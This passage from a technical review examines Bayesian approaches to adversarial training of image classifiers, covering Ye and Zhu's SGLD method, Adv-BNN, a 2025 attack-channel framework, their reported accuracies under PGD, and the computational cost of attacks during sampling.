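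A blog summary by seunghan96, in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning (NeurIPS 2018)*, gives the practical details. The cost c is the squared distance between the original and altered inputs, and SGLD draws the altered inputs. With a step size η, its basic update for one input is

$$\tilde x \leftarrow \tilde x + \eta\big[\nabla_{\tilde x}L(\theta,\tilde x,y) - 2\lambda(\tilde x - x)\big] + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi.$$

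Ye and Zhu sampled the weights with an adaptive form of SGHMC without the momentum, which leaves a preconditioned Langevin step. They then averaged the predictions of the saved networks.

Most of the perturbation may be noise. If the loss is nearly linear around x with gradient g, the altered input follows a Gaussian centred on x + g/(2λ), with variance 1/(2λ) per pixel. With λ = 50, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel and moves an MNIST image by a Euclidean distance of about 2.8. The shift along the gradient has length ‖g‖/100, so it matches the noise only if the gradient has length 280. The gradient is usually close to zero for an image that the network classifies correctly with near certainty. A short SGLD run may not reach this distribution, but based on this calculation, sampled attacks may be much weaker than PGD.

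*How to beat a Bayesian adversary* (Ding, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses an attack with adjustable strength. The attacker samples the perturbation δ within the budget, with density proportional to exp(γL(θ, x + δ, y)). At γ = 0 the perturbations are uniform noise, and as γ grows they concentrate on the worst cases, so the method approaches ordinary adversarial training. Ding and colleagues optimize the weights instead of sampling them. Comparing optimized and sampled weights under this attacker, at the same γ, would therefore isolate the effect of weight sampling.

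Ye and Zhu's method also has a formal flaw. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* proves that no joint distribution over θ and D̃ has both of their sampling steps as its conditionals. Matching the weight step requires a joint distribution of the form exp(−L) p(θ) h(D̃, D), where h does not depend on θ. Matching the data step would then require h to be proportional to exp(2L − λc), which does depend on θ. The alternating chain may still converge, but not to the posterior of any single model. The proof does not cover how well the method works in practice.

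The published NeurIPS reviews of *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018) had already raised the question of what the joint posterior was. According to the reviews, the experiments used FashionMNIST and traffic signs, with five samples. The paper's abstract claims superiority over existing methods. One reviewer judged the method slightly better than the other adversarial-training baselines, while another saw little advantage in two of the plots and slightly worse results at small ε.

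Even a clear lead would be hard to attribute to sampling, because averaging five networks can help however they were trained. A useful control would be to train five networks independently with ordinary adversarial training and attack their averaged prediction. Another would be to keep the weight sampler but generate the perturbations with PGD, to test whether sampling the attacks matters.

In his 2021 thesis, Gallego Alcalá proposed a related defence based on adversarial risk analysis, which treats the attacker's choice as uncertain to the defender and drops the game-theoretic assumption that each side knows the other's aims. He combines this approach with scalable Bayesian methods, including SGLD, and tests the defence against FGSM and against PGD with a limit on the sum of the absolute pixel changes. That limit lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot, so the PGD results are not comparable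 with those for a per-pixel limit. As with Ye and Zhu's method, the control for measuring the benefit of sampling would be an ordinary network trained on the same attacks.

### Adv-BNN: the variational counterpart

Liu and colleagues considered SGLD for their network, Adv-BNN, but chose VI because it draws independent samples more cheaply. Adv-BNN fits independent Gaussians q by maximizing

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i+\delta_i,\theta)\big] - a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big), \qquad 0<a\le 1.$$

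Here a single perturbation per image must be effective against the whole distribution of networks. A factor a below 1 reduces the prior's influence, which usually makes the sampled networks more alike, as a cold posterior does.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.035, Liu and colleagues reported 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 31.1% for ordinary adversarial training. On a subset of ImageNet at ε = 0.02, the figures were 24.6% and 7.5%. Accuracy on clean images was about one percentage point lower than with ordinary adversarial training on both datasets.

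Random weights gave no protection without adversarial examples in training. A variational network trained on clean images was no more robust than an ordinary one. The two also had similar weaknesses, since attacks computed on either one reduced the other's accuracy by about 85% as much as direct attacks did. Among the networks with defences, the figure was 50% to 60%.

Much of Adv-BNN's reported gain over adversarial training came from testing with the weak attack described earlier. On STL-10, the lead disappeared once Zimmermann strengthened the attack and retuned the baseline. He then retrained Adv-BNN with the stronger attack, averaging gradients over several draws of the weights during training as well as testing. The table compares all three models under that attack, without the averaging for the ordinary network because its weights are not random.

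| Model | Clean | ε = 0.035 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, adversarial training retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| Adv-BNN, original training | 59.9% | 30.3% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, retrained on the stronger attack | 53.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

The retrained model leads by 0.6 and 2.6 points. With 8,000 test images in STL-10, chance differences in the test set could easily produce the smaller gap but probably not the larger one. Tuning could explain either gap, since retuning the ordinary network raised its accuracy by more than the gap at both budgets. Zimmermann himself says the advantage may reflect the choice of settings.

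He did not test CIFAR-10 or the ImageNet subset because of problems in the released code, so the evidence for the larger leads on those datasets still comes from the weaker attack. A fair comparison would give both methods the same tuning budget. To isolate the effect of averaging, one could set Adv-BNN's weights to their means and attack that single network. If its robust accuracy were close to that of the full Adv-BNN, the random weights would have contributed little.

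### The 2025 framework and its attack channel

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* replaces the worst perturbation with an *attack channel* p(x′|x, θ), a probability distribution for what the attacker will do to an input x. The resulting robust posterior is

$$p(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(\cdot\mid x_i,\theta)}\big[p(y_i\mid x',\theta)\big].$$

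The method reduces to ordinary adversarial training if the channel always returns the worst perturbation, the prior is flat, and a single best θ replaces the posterior. Averaging over the channel also gives label probabilities that sum to 1, provided the attack does not depend on the label. Most of the attacks used for training in the experiments do depend on the label, so the probabilities may not sum to 1.

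An SG-MCMC method could sample this posterior, but the gradient of the exact target gives more weight to failed attacks than to successful ones. If an image has K sampled attacks that leave the correct class with probabilities p₁, …, p_K, attack k's log-probability gradient gets weight p_k/Σp_j. For example, if one attack fails and leaves a probability of 0.9, while another succeeds and leaves 0.01, the failed attack gets 99% of the weight. The framework instead uses VI with a simplified objective that averages the log-probabilities, which gives both attacks equal weight. This simplification may make the defence stronger as well as easier to compute.

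The classification experiments used a small convolutional network trained on MNIST and limited the L2 norm of the change to each image. The table gives accuracy for a norm of 2, or about 0.07 per pixel when the change is spread evenly over the image.

| Defence | Clean | One-step attack | 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| Adversarial training, one-step attacks | 87% | 44% | 14% |
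| One-step attacks with Gaussian noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| Mixture of noisy attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Attacks from a learned network | 96% | 81% | 60% |
| Online purification | 89% | 83% | 81% |

The second to fifth defences all trained on a mix of clean and altered images. Adding noise to the one-step attacks raised accuracy under PGD from 14% to 67%. Averaging cannot explain this gain, because all the models, including the baselines, are Bayesian networks trained with VI. The noise made the difference, but the baseline was also weak, reaching only 44% against the kind of attack it had trained on and losing nine points of clean accuracy. On the California housing data, the same form of adversarial training gave a typical prediction error of 1.58 under a one-step attack, worse than the 0.44 with no defence.

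An ordinary network can also be trained with noise. Ding and colleagues cite a 2020 result that training on FGSM from a random starting point is as effective as training on PGD. The experiments therefore need two more controls, an ordinary network trained on PGD examples and another trained on the same noisy one-step attacks. If the second network also reached about 67%, the robust posterior would have added nothing to accuracy under attack.

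Online purification works at prediction time and needs no adversarial training, so a user could apply it to a saved SG-MCMC ensemble. It weights each training image by the probability that the channel would have turned it into the observed input, then averages the ensemble's predictions for those training images. It also gives more weight to networks that better explain the observed input. To save memory, the experiments used a random set of 100 training images and five sampled networks. Its 81% is the best result under PGD, but the method should be tested against an attack that averages gradients over many random sets of training images before that figure is taken as evidence of robustness. The method also takes 2.47 seconds per image instead of 1.6 milliseconds.

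### The cost of an attack at every step

An attack with k steps adds k forward and backward passes to each step of the sampler. The table converts this into ordinary training epochs for two of the sampling runs described earlier.

| Sampling run | No attack | One-step attack | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| cSGLD on CIFAR-10 | 200 | 400 | 2,200 |
| SGLD in the HMC benchmark | 10,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 |

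The measured times in the 2025 framework are close to this estimate for one-step attacks. Training on the mixture of noisy attacks took 4.69 milliseconds per batch, compared with 2.48 for standard training.

Ding and colleagues reduce the computation by updating a set of perturbations alongside the weights, instead of completing a new attack before every weight update. For variational networks, Däubener and colleagues attack one network whose weights are the posterior means, which took 4.2 times less computation than existing attacks of comparable strength. This doesn't reduce the computation in the SGLD step on U_adv, which already attacks only the current network. Starting from an adversarially trained network is a better option for long chains because it shortens the burn-in.

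Adversarial training adds no more computation to cSGLD than to ordinary training of the same length. Training a single network for 200 epochs on ten-step PGD also takes the equivalent of 2,200 epochs, and cSGLD would produce 12 networks for the same computation. A controlled experiment is therefore feasible. One could train a single network, a snapshot ensemble and a cSGLD ensemble on the same attacks for 200 epochs, save the same number of networks for each ensemble, and run AutoAttack on the single network and on each ensemble's averaged prediction. The gap between the single network and the snapshot ensemble would measure the benefit of averaging, and the gap between the two ensembles that of the injected noise.
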